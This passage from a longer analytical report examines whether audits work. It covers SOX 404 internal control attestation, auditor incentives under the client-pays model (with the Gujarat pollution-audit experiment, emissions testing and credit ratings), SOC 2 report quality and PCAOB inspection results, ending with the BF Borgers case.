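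The $719 million is the cost to weigh against the audit fees, because the $935 million fall was coming anyway and the delay mostly moved the loss from shareholders who sold before it to those who bought from them. Audits would have to prevent 54% of the $719 million to cover their fees. The study also estimated that 9.3% of exempt companies reporting effective controls had ineffective ones, and that attestation would cut this to 5.8%, a reduction of 38%. If the $719 million covers every company that misreported, preventing 38% of it would have saved about $270 million, less than the audit fees. The case for the audit would then depend on its benefits to investors who would otherwise overpay, and on any fraud or error it deters.

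Fraud is the harder test, because senior managers can override controls. Donelson, Ege and McInnis examined about 14,000 auditor opinions on large and mid-sized companies, then looked for lawsuits and enforcement actions that revealed fraud in the following three years. The American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule provides* (2017), a press release on the study, reports that 36 of the 127 frauds followed an auditor's report of a material weakness. Fraud revelations were 80% to 90% more common at companies with a reported weakness than at companies in general. In three-quarters of the 36 cases, the fraud was already under way, undetected, at the time of the audit. The link between reported weaknesses and fraud came from company-wide failings, such as general incompetence in accounting, not from flaws in particular accounts.

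These results support treating an adverse opinion as a warning, but a clean opinion gives only modest reassurance. If auditors report weaknesses at 5% to 16% of companies where no fraud comes to light, the clean-report formula implies that a clean opinion lowers the odds of a later fraud revelation by about 15% to 25%. The actual reduction in the odds of fraud may be smaller, because the study could count only exposed frauds, and a disclosed weakness may lead regulators and lawyers to look harder.

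### How often auditors report a weakness in time

Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, estimated the detection rate by studying companies that had restated their accounts because of errors traceable to weak controls. Only 32.4% of these companies had reported a material weakness when they issued the original accounts. The rest, and their auditors, had called the controls effective. The share reporting a weakness fell over the period, which is a reason to doubt that the decline in reported weaknesses after the law's first years reflected better controls.

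Incentives seemed to affect whether companies reported existing weaknesses. Companies were less likely to report one if they needed to raise money, were large, used one of the biggest audit firms or paid their auditor more for other services. They were more likely to report one if the auditor had put in more effort, or if the company had recently changed its auditor or managers, since a new finance chief can blame a weakness on their predecessor.

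A larger sample gives a similar answer. Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) studied 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. According to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, 134 had reported a material weakness before the restatement and 525 had not. Of those 525, 314 acknowledged weak controls only when they restated, too late to warn anyone. Counting the companies that admitted a weakness at either time gives

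**134 / (134 + 314) = 134 / 448 ≈ 30%.**

The other 211 companies never acknowledged a weakness. If all of them had one, the rate falls to 134/659, or 20%. GAO cites a 2023 study in which 34% of restating companies had received an adverse opinion on their controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. These studies cover similar companies and probably many of the same restatements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

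The 30% figure may also be well below the true rate, because a sample of restating companies leaves out those that fixed a reported weakness and never had to restate. Suppose 100 companies have a material weakness and auditors report 60 of them. Most of the 60 fix the problem, and only 12 later restate. Of the 40 whose weakness went unreported, 28 restate. A researcher who looks only at the 40 companies that restated finds that 12 had a warning and calculates a detection rate of 30%, when the true rate was 60%. Hindsight also lowers the estimate, since a company explaining an error may blame a control that had looked adequate before.

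Other omissions push the 30% figure up. The sample also leaves out companies whose weak controls nobody noticed, and an auditor who misses a weakness may well miss the resulting error too. Weaknesses that end in a restatement are presumably worse than average and easier to find, and Rice and Weber caution that their result may not hold for weaknesses that never lead to one. The 30% is best read as the share of harmful weaknesses that investors were warned about, since nobody has measured the share of all weaknesses that auditors catch.

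That 30% share still matters to an investor, because it matches the detection rate of the weak auditor in the earlier example, whose clean reports were worth little. Auditors had this record even though they were licensed and inspected, worked from a detailed standard, and already audited the companies' accounts.

### The price of candour

Rice, Weber and Wu then asked what happened to these companies after they restated. If the law worked as Congress intended, companies that had not disclosed their weaknesses would have suffered more than those that had. They found no evidence of this, and the companies that had disclosed weaknesses generally fared worse.

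| After the restatement | Added likelihood for companies that had reported a weakness |
|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action | About 6% |
| Shareholder class action | 5% to 10% |
| Departure of the chief executive or finance chief | 15% to 26% |
| Change of auditor | 6% to 9% |

The comparison controlled for the size and length of the misstatement and the stock market's reaction, and the pattern held among companies that appeared to have misreported on purpose. Rice, Weber and Wu suggest that an earlier admission makes it hard for managers to claim later that they did not know, and so gives the SEC a better chance of winning its case.

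Regulators may reasonably punish a company that reported a weakness and then restated more than one that didn't know it had a weakness, because the first had been warned and still failed to prevent the error or correct it in time. The study also covers only companies that restated. A company that reports a weakness, fixes it and never restates avoids all four penalties, and this may be the more common result of reporting one. But a manager who isn't sure of being able to fix a weakness still has a reason to prefer not to find it. The SEC could change that by penalising companies that fail to report weaknesses they should have found, though Rice, Weber and Wu concede that this would be difficult because so much depends on judgment.

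### Costs and voluntary demand

Companies do not disclose what they pay for the controls audit, because auditors charge a single fee for controls and accounts together. GAO therefore tracked total audit fees at 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. The median company's fee rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the first year under the requirement. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, as some companies paid for a practice audit, and they rose by another $47,000 the year after. The sample was too small to represent all companies, but the SEC's 2019 estimate was similar, at $210,000 per company per year.

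Fees made up almost half of companies' total spending on section 404, according to a 2013 survey of companies subject to attestation that GAO analysed. The rest went on staff, consultants and software, some of which management would need for its own assessment anyway. Much of the cost is the same whatever the company's size, so it is a greater burden for small companies. One biotechnology company expected attestation to double its $500,000 audit fee and add $400,000 in internal costs. A member of the board's audit committee at a larger company told GAO that auditors had spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and blamed the regulator's demands for the increase.

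Few companies buy this audit unless they have to. The SEC estimates that less than 6% of exempt companies did so in 2024, and the share never rose much above 7% between 2005 and 2011. Since 2020, the cover of the annual report has had a box that shows whether the auditor attested to the controls, so a company that buys the audit can easily show investors that it did. More than nine in ten exempt companies leave the box empty, so investors can infer very little about any one of these companies from an empty box.

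In 2020 the SEC exempted most companies with revenue under $100 million from the internal control audit, including many that had been paying for it, which allowed a cleaner test. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit Requirement* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019, later updated to cover the results) compared these companies with others just above the revenue line. The exempted companies rarely kept the audit. Compared with the others, they showed no measurable increase in material weaknesses, misstatements or the unusual accounting adjustments that can signal manipulation.

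This is the best evidence against the mandate, and it is more recent than most of the evidence in its favour. However, some weaknesses go undetected when the auditor stops testing controls, so the number that companies report could stay level while the real number rises. Misstatements are a better measure, but they can take years to surface, and controls built under an audit do not deteriorate immediately. A company with almost no sales also has less to misstate than the machinery maker in the example above.

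Low voluntary demand shows that managers think the audit costs their company more than it brings in, but not whether the audit is worthwhile for society as a whole. Some of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for it, such as investors who trust the market more or companies that would otherwise compete against rivals with false accounts. The SEC makes this point, although it also argues that managers are best placed to judge the costs and benefits for their own company.

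### The SEC's 2026 proposal

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to limit the attestation requirement to companies that have had a public float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years and have filed public reports for at least five years. About 81% of companies would be exempt, but they hold only 6.5% of the total public float, so most of investors' money would remain in companies whose auditors examine the controls. Over half of all companies are already exempt because they are in the SEC's smallest category. Another 1,596 would become exempt, which is 26.7% of all companies and about 60% of those now subject to the requirement.

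The SEC had not adopted the proposal by November 2026. The public file on the proposal, *Comments on Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations* (2026), shows that SEC staff were still meeting interested groups that month. In a July letter to the agency, Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler categories but opposes the plan in its current form. He argues that the SEC would turn a temporary exemption that Congress gave young companies into the permanent default for most of the market, and he questions whether it has the legal authority to do so.

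The proposal's economic case is weaker than the 6.5% figure makes it seem. If each of the 1,596 companies saved $219,000 a year, the total would be about $350 million. The SEC's data imply that outsiders hold more than $2 trillion of these companies' shares, so the saving is less than two cents a year for every $100 invested. Larger companies pay higher fees, but even at four times GAO's figure the saving would be about six cents. The audit would be worth that much even if it prevented only a little fraud or error.

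It is uncertain whether the audit does so at companies of this size. The exemption studies by Ge and colleagues and by McCallen and colleagues covered much smaller companies or companies with little revenue. The SEC expects the audit to uncover less at bigger companies, which have better controls and more analysts watching them. It concedes that much of the research dates from the law's early years. But Rice and Weber found that larger companies were less likely to report the weaknesses they had, so their low rate of reported weaknesses is poor evidence that they don't need the audit.

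## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that has to buy an audit usually chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. This client-pays model is so common that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, knew of no market in which the audited party did not directly hire its auditor. The model gives an auditor who finds a problem a reason to keep quiet about it, so audits can reveal few problems even when the auditors are highly skilled.

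### The price of an honest report

Suppose an auditor has found a violation and must decide whether to report it. If the auditor passes the client anyway, there is a chance *q* that someone will catch the false pass, which would cost the auditor *L* in fines and lost business. Telling the truth raises the chance of losing the client by *r*, and the client's future fees are worth *F*. An auditor who cares only about money reports the violation when

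**q × L ≥ r × F**

Let *F* be 100, *r* 0.5 and *L* 500. If the chance of getting caught is 2%, a false pass has an expected cost of 10 and an honest report has an expected cost of 50, so the auditor passes the violator. If the chance is 20%, the expected cost of a false pass rises to 100, so the auditor reports the violation. The decision changes at 10%, where both expected costs are 50.

A government could instead raise the penalty. If the chance of getting caught is 2%, *L* would have to be at least 2,500, which may be more than a small audit firm owns. The government could also have someone other than the client appoint the auditor, which lowers *r*, or limit how many years an auditor may keep a client, which lowers *F*. A term limit does less to deter an auditor known for leniency, who can replace one departing client with another.

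The inequality leaves out conscience, which keeps many auditors honest even when honesty loses them money. It also leaves out effort, since an auditor who intends to pass the client anyway doesn't need to take any measurements. If honest work costs *c* more than filling in the form, the auditor reports only when *q × L* is at least *r × F + c*. If *c* is 60, even a 20% chance of getting caught is too low, because the false pass costs 100 and honesty costs 110.

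### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, set up the country's first system of third-party environmental audits. Plants likely to pollute heavily must hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the state pollution regulator. The scheme had many of the safeguards reformers usually ask for. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed a false report.

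Nobody involved thought the audit system worked. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors presumably skipped some readings. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to act on. Industry then asked the court to abolish the audits because the regulator was ignoring them, but the court refused.

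Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible small and medium-sized plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 to the new arrangement and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before.

| Change | How it worked | What it did to the auditor's incentives |
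|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers chose the auditor, and the plant could not replace it | Lowered *r*, the added chance of losing the client |
| Fixed pay from a central pool | The auditor received 45,000 rupees (about $900) whatever it found | Stopped the plant from paying for a result, and covered the cost of measurement |
| Backchecks | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced and typically ten days later | Raised *q*, the chance of getting caught |
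| Pay for accuracy, in the second year | The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000 | Raised *L*, the cost of getting caught |

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks at plants that still hired their own auditors. They did not warn those auditors or pass the results to the regulator, so these backchecks show how auditors behaved in the ordinary market.

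The clearest example is particulate matter, the soot and dust from a plant's boiler. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of readings were within the legal limit, with 73% falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the backchecks, only 19% of readings fell in that band and 59% were over the limit. The auditors evidently made up readings that would not attract attention. If the plants had been aiming to pollute just under the limit, the backcheck readings would have clustered there too.

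The results for all pollutants give an upper-bound estimate of the detection rate, defined here as the share of excessive readings that the auditor reported as excessive. It is an upper bound because it assumes that every violation the auditors reported was real.

| Readings late in the second year | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit, according to backchecks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
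| Over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Highest possible detection rate | 35% | 86% |
| Lowest possible share of "passing" readings that were really over the limit | 34% | 8% |

Under the old arrangement, at least a third of the passing readings were false. The new arrangement cut false passes by about 80%. Assigned auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, while backchecks found 14% in that range.

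In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant it had been assigned to than at one that had hired it. The improvement therefore did not come from better auditors, since these firms could evidently measure pollution accurately when they had a financial incentive to do so.

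### What the plants did, and why

Six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with assigned auditors. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, a reduction of that size would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit of 30.

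Yet the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Many plants were so far over the limit that a large reduction still left them in violation. The dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions, and they also had the most to lose from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was above the limit but less than one and a half times it. Audits therefore changed conduct mainly where the regulator was prepared to act on them. The size of the average fall in pollution is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping those extreme readings shrinks the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

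Every plant in the new arrangement got the whole package, so comparing the two groups doesn't show how much each part contributed. Separating the parts would have required several more randomly chosen groups, and the sample was too small for that. Some parts would probably fail alone. Paying auditors from a central pool doesn't stop a plant from shopping for a lenient auditor if it can still choose one. Without backchecks, an assigned auditor can take both the higher fee and a bribe.

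Auditors in the new arrangement reported higher pollution from the start, before their pay depended on accuracy. When accuracy pay began in the second year, their reported readings rose by another 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. This suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect, provided that nothing else changed for these auditors at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that backchecks improved accuracy. Auditors who had recently faced one at a plant that hired them became more accurate at such plants, even though the plants still paid them.

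Higher pay alone was probably not enough to make auditors honest. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not measuring at all, while the fee rose by only 21,000. The average auditor would therefore have lost money by becoming honest, unless dishonesty had also become riskier.

The reform's costs are roughly estimated at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, although the cost figure omits some of what plants spent on cutting pollution and the benefit figure relies on uncertain estimates of the harm pollution does. The money in the central pool was raised for the study, so the experiment did not test whether plants would willingly pay into such a pool. The experiment's two years may also have been too short for plants and auditors to find ways to corrupt the engineering colleges.

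Backchecks were possible because a second team could take readings from the same chimney or outlet within days. An auditor's judgment about whether a company's managers take risk seriously is much harder to check this way.

### Smog tests, factories and bond ratings

Most of the other evidence is observational, so it is weaker on cause and effect, but it covers richer countries and other kinds of inspection. New York State requires regular emissions tests on cars and licenses private garages to carry them out. A driver whose car fails faces a repair bill and can take the car elsewhere next time. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined whether competition among garages made the tests more lenient.

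Using 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages, Bennett and colleagues found that garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates. These garages were also more likely to lose the customers they failed, so competition raises *r* in the inequality. New garages were more lenient too, presumably because they had customers to win. By one estimate, these practices could have let through 39,000 cars that should have failed. It is fairer to compare that figure with the number of cars that would fail an honest test than with all 28 million tests, because most cars would pass.

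Competition normally gives customers more of what they want, and the garages' customers wanted a pass, so competition encouraged leniency. The effect should be strongest where rules restrict price competition, since garages then have little besides leniency to compete on. A government that licenses more auditors to relieve a shortage will shorten the queue and lower the fee, but it will also make it easier for clients to replace an auditor who finds a problem.

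Clothing and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, unpaid overtime and unsafe buildings. Sometimes the brand pays and sometimes the factory does. In a 2016 study of nearly 17,000 of these audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid, when a team member had visited the factory before, or when the team had less training. Brands did not choose at random which audits to pay for, and they may pay for those of the factories that worry them most, so payment may explain only part of the difference. Even a brand that pays may want to know about a dangerous factory without having a written record of the danger.

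Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and the bond's issuer usually pays for the grade. In 2006 the agency Moody's gave its highest rating to thousands of securities built from American mortgages. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of them. House prices fell further than most forecasters expected, so the downgrades alone do not show that payment corrupted the ratings.

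Two 2011 studies of credit rating agencies, summarised by Duflo and colleagues, give more direct evidence. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex securities more accurately than the team handling new business. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades, so some people at the agency apparently had better information than its published ratings reflected. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

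American reforms after these failures mostly did not change who chose the auditor or rating agency. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the auditors' regulator and restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients. It did not require companies to change audit firms periodically, although three former SEC chairmen had argued for this. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to charge upfront, so that an issuer could no longer collect several opinions and pay only for the one it liked, but the issuer could still choose a different agency next time. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain new securities, but the final law required the SEC only to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it.

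### SOC 2 reports

The SOC 2 reports that business customers demand from their suppliers also follow the client-pays model. The supplier hires and pays an accounting firm to examine its security controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA).

Dozens of software vendors now sell tools that automatically collect evidence for an examination, and many also refer their customers to accounting firms. In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* described vendors that promised results in weeks or even hours, and accountants who felt pressure to keep up. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said that some firms' reports were identical except for the client's logo. The magazine belongs to the accountants' professional body, and O'Brien's firm competes with cheaper firms, so both have an interest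 in making this complaint. The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient, and some accountants agree that automatically collected evidence is better than folders of screenshots.

Referrals can make an auditor less willing to report a violation. Suppose a vendor sends an accounting firm 50 clients, each worth 100 in future fees. One adverse report is unlikely to end the relationship, so assume it raises the chance of losing all 50 clients by only 5 percentage points. Reporting the violation then costs the firm 250 in expected fees (5% of 5,000), five times the figure in the first example. If a false pass still costs the firm 500 when caught, the chance of getting caught has to reach 50% before the firm reports the violation.

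Some contracts give the vendor even more power. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, an April 2026 guide to professional ethics, a vendor may sell the examination as part of a package and set the auditor's fee, impose a deadline, or sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client. Other contracts forbid the auditor to disparage the vendor, or make the auditor pay the vendor for access to the evidence. The guide warns that such terms may destroy the auditor's independence. It also lists a "100% pass rate" among the promises an auditor may not advertise.

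A dispute over one of these vendors, Delve, became public in March 2026. The start-up, founded in 2023, offered to use AI to get companies through SOC 2 and similar schemes in days, and one of its founders had told Inc. in January that it had more than 1,000 customers. In *Delve*, the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) accused the company of inventing evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions for accounting firms that signed them without checking. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported the accusations and Delve's denial, and named clients that had moved to competitors.

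*SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) repeats the allegation that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and treats it as evidence of a wider weakness, though Chio runs a company that sells another way of checking suppliers. Reports on similar software can legitimately share descriptions of standard controls, so similar wording would not prove fraud, but identical risk assessments and test results for hundreds of different companies would be very hard to explain innocently.

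The AICPA has begun to look for this kind of copying. Accounting firms already review one another's work, and in May 2026 the AICPA told reviewers that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. A reviewer who sees warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, may now select about five examinations and compare their risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. This takes little effort and raises *q* for firms that copy and paste. It would not catch an auditor who writes a new report for each client but leaves out the bad news. Catching that auditor would take something like a backcheck of the client's systems.

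### Does reputation keep auditors honest?

Auditors can reasonably reply that their signature is worth buying only if people believe it. The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo argued in 1981 that this should make large firms more trustworthy, because they have more clients to lose. A firm with 1,000 clients worth 100 each could lose 100,000 if one false report ruined its reputation. If an honest report would cost it 50, it should refuse to lie whenever the chance of exposure is above 0.05%.

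Reputation does have measurable effects. ComROAD, a German technology company audited by KPMG, turned out in 2002 to have invented nearly all of its revenue. German law gave auditors substantial protection from shareholders' lawsuits, so any harm to KPMG's other clients would mostly reflect the damage to KPMG's reputation. Weber, Willenborg and Zhang found in 2008 that those clients' share prices fell by about 3% around the scandal, and that more clients than usual left KPMG. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

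Arthur Andersen had as much reputation to lose as almost any firm in the world, and it earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, less than 1% of its revenue. DeAngelo's argument would predict that it had no reason to protect this client. But the decisions were made by the partners who handled Enron. Losing the account could damage their careers, while the harm from exposure would fall on tens of thousands of colleagues. In restatement studies of American companies, clients of the biggest audit firms were also less likely than others to report the control weaknesses they had, which gives little support to the idea that size protects honesty.

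Reputation works best when the people who rely on a report can tell a good auditor from a bad one and can make the client hire the good one. Investors can do some of this by paying less for the shares of a company whose auditor they distrust. A large customer can do it by rejecting a SOC 2 report that looks copied, which leaves the supplier to pay for another. A New York driver has no such reason to seek out a strict garage, because other people breathe most of the exhaust. A garage known for failing cars will therefore have fewer customers.

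## Who inspects the auditors

Until 2002, American accounting firms mostly reviewed one another. In January of that year, a month after Enron's bankruptcy, Arthur Andersen announced that it had passed a review by its rival Deloitte. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced peer review for auditors of listed companies with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit supervised by the SEC.

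A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a listed company. The PCAOB writes the auditing standards, inspects some of each firm's audits and publishes the failings it finds. It can also fine firms and auditors or bar them from this work. Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, so an audit firm cannot choose its inspector or withhold the inspector's funding. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least every three years.

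### One inspection

PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) describes KPMG's latest inspection, for which inspectors selected 64 audits, mostly of accounts for 2024. They picked 48 because of their risks, such as accounts that seemed more likely to be wrong, and 12 at random. The other four went to a team that studies particular topics, such as audit work that firms send to offshore service centres. Inspectors read the parts of the auditor's file that cover the riskiest subjects, rather than repeating the audit. At KPMG, they reviewed revenue in 43 audits and inventory in 20.

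Suppose a client values its unsold machines at $30 million. The inspector checks the audit file for evidence that the auditor tested the assumptions behind that figure. If the auditor only read a memo from the client's managers, the inspector writes up the gap and the firm responds. If the gap is serious, the audit goes in Part I.A of the inspection report, which lists audits where the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The published "deficiency rate" is the share of inspected audits on that list.

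The firm then has 30 days to object to a draft report, and the board may change the findings. After the board issues the final version, the firm has another 30 days to ask the SEC for a review before publication. The public report identifies clients only by letter, so the shareholders of "Issuer A" do not learn that their company's audit was deficient. By law, criticisms of the firm's overall quality control stay secret unless the firm fails to address them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months.

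A company's accounts can be correct even if the audit was deficient, since the machines may really be worth $30 million. Of the 64 KPMG audits they reviewed, inspectors put eight in Part I.A, and none of the eight led to a restatement or a withdrawn opinion. PCAOB (2026) reports that ten of 29 audits at BDO, a smaller firm, were deficient, and that one client restated its accounts as a result. Inspectors often cannot tell whether accounts are wrong, because they see only the auditor's file and the client's public filings and have no access to the client's books or managers. In Gujarat, by contrast, the engineering colleges could take a second reading at the same chimney.

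The way inspectors choose audits also raises the deficiency rate. All eight of KPMG's deficient audits were among the 48 that inspectors chose for their risks, a rate of 17%. Inspectors found none among the 12 they chose at random, but 12 is a very small sample. Even if 22% of all KPMG's audits were deficient, a random sample of 12 would include none about 5% of the time.

### Deficiency rates up to 2025

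Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 29% of audits in 2020 and 34% in 2021, and expected about 40% in 2022. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) puts the rate at nearly half in 2023 and 39% in 2024. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest figures for the six largest firms.

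| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| Ernst & Young (EY) | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| *Big Four together* | *26%* | *20%* | *8%* | *256* |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |

Deficiencies are also common in audits by smaller firms and audits of simpler clients. Eight mid-sized firms had deficiencies in about half of their inspected audits in 2024. Among audits of brokerage firms, which the PCAOB inspects under a separate programme, the rate was 66% in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

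The Big Four's improvement in PCAOB inspections in 2025 was suspiciously large. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a PCAOB lawyer, puts the odds that chance explains it at 1 in 14,000. Had the trend since 2022 continued, the deficiency rate would have been about 17%. Kramer suspects that the PCAOB's new board, or the SEC, removed findings that the inspectors had proposed, though he concedes that this is speculative. The previous year's four reports all carried the same date, but this time the dates ran from 21 May for Deloitte and KPMG to 22 July for EY, the most improved firm. The PCAOB's chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, and Kramer asks whether they stayed out of decisions about it.

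There is also evidence of real improvement. In September 2025, months before the new board took office, the PCAOB's acting chair reported falling deficiency rates at the six firms (Thomson Reuters, *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, 2025). Rates also fell sharply at BDO and Grant Thornton, which have less political influence. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But the early results show only the direction of the change, so they do not rule out later edits. The draft reports would show whether findings were changed, but the law keeps them secret. Kramer suggests that directors of the firms' clients ask their auditors which findings changed between the draft and the final report, and why, since neither the law nor the PCAOB's rules stop auditors from telling them.

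### Does inspection improve audits?

Every American firm that audits listed companies faces inspection, so researchers have to look abroad for uninspected firms to use as a comparison. Foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States fall under the same rules, but some governments have kept the inspectors out. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors in those countries with auditors open to inspection. Those open to inspection reported more material weaknesses and warned more often that a client might not survive the year. Their clients' profits also showed fewer signs of manipulation. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began, and the result held whether or not a country had its own audit regulator.

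One of those measures, the number of warnings about a client's survival, is doubtful. Aobdia's *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* found in confidential inspection data that audits with such a warning were more likely to be deficient. Auditors may issue the warnings partly to protect themselves, so an increase does not necessarily mean better work. The increase in reported material weaknesses is stronger evidence of improvement.

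*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox 2017) examines how American audit firms responded to critical inspection reports. The 2015 draft covers 13,933 opinions on companies' financial controls for 2010 to 2013. It compares each firm with itself over time and allows for changes that affected all firms in a given year. When the share of a firm's inspected audits with deficient controls work rose from about 3% to 39%, the predicted chance that the firm would give a client an adverse opinion rose from 2.0% to 5.2%. Criticism of other parts of the firm's audits had no such effect. The adverse opinions also went more often to clients whose accounts were wrong, so the firms were probably not just issuing more of them to please inspectors.

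If all the extra adverse opinions were deserved, audit firms with mild inspection reports missed at least three in five of the weaknesses they could have reported. This fits the restatement studies, in which only about 30% of companies with harmful weaknesses had warned investors in time.

Inspection also makes audits more expensive. DeFond and Lennox found that fees rose after critical reports, though the increase was statistically significant only at the firms that the PCAOB inspects every year. They interpret the increase as payment for more thorough work. Auditors complain that inspectors often penalise poor paperwork, and if they are right, some of the extra money pays for more documentation. The PCAOB replies that it accepts other persuasive evidence that an auditor did the work, though not the auditor's word alone. Better paperwork alone could not explain the extra adverse opinions,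 but inspection could lead to both more thorough work and more paperwork.

Other evidence is less favourable. DeFond and Lennox discuss a 2011 study by Gramling and colleagues, which found no significant change in small audit firms' warnings about clients' survival after inspectors criticised their work on the subject. Such criticism is rare, however. In interviews from 2015, auditors attributed many of the inspectors' findings to differences in professional judgment.

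Any improvement may also be limited to the audits that inspectors are likely to choose. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* examined firms' internal inspections, which staff can often predict. Teams put more effort into audits due for inspection and returned to their previous level after a good rating. In 2019, KPMG paid the SEC $50 million after former PCAOB staff gave it confidential plans for which audits the PCAOB would inspect and some of its auditors altered files in advance.

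An audit firm seems to lose little business after a bad inspection report. DeFond and Lennox cite a 2010 study that found no significant loss of market share among American firms. Investors take some notice, at least when the auditor is small. *The Association between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting* found that companies with a small, deficient auditor sold new shares at a larger discount.

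### BF Borgers

BF Borgers, an accounting firm in Lakewood, Colorado, specialised in small companies whose shares mostly traded outside the big exchanges. Over three inspections, PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 audits they reviewed, while the firm's client list more than doubled.

| Inspection | Deficient audits | Listed clients |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8 of 9 | 80 |
| 2021 | 10 of 10 | 168 |
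| 2022 | 11 of 11 | More than 170 |

The first two rows come from the PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022). The 2022 inspection result comes from Accounting Today's *SEC shuts down auditor BF Borgers*, and the number of clients comes from Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers*.

By 2021, inspectors had seen systemic problems at the firm. One partner was responsible for 147 audits in a year, which leaves less than two working days for each. Two people carried out the required final review on about 96% of the firm's audits, and the inspectors doubted that either knew enough to do it. Reviewers signed off through a shared login that other staff could also use. In one audit, the firm did nothing to test whether customers owed the client the money it claimed they did.

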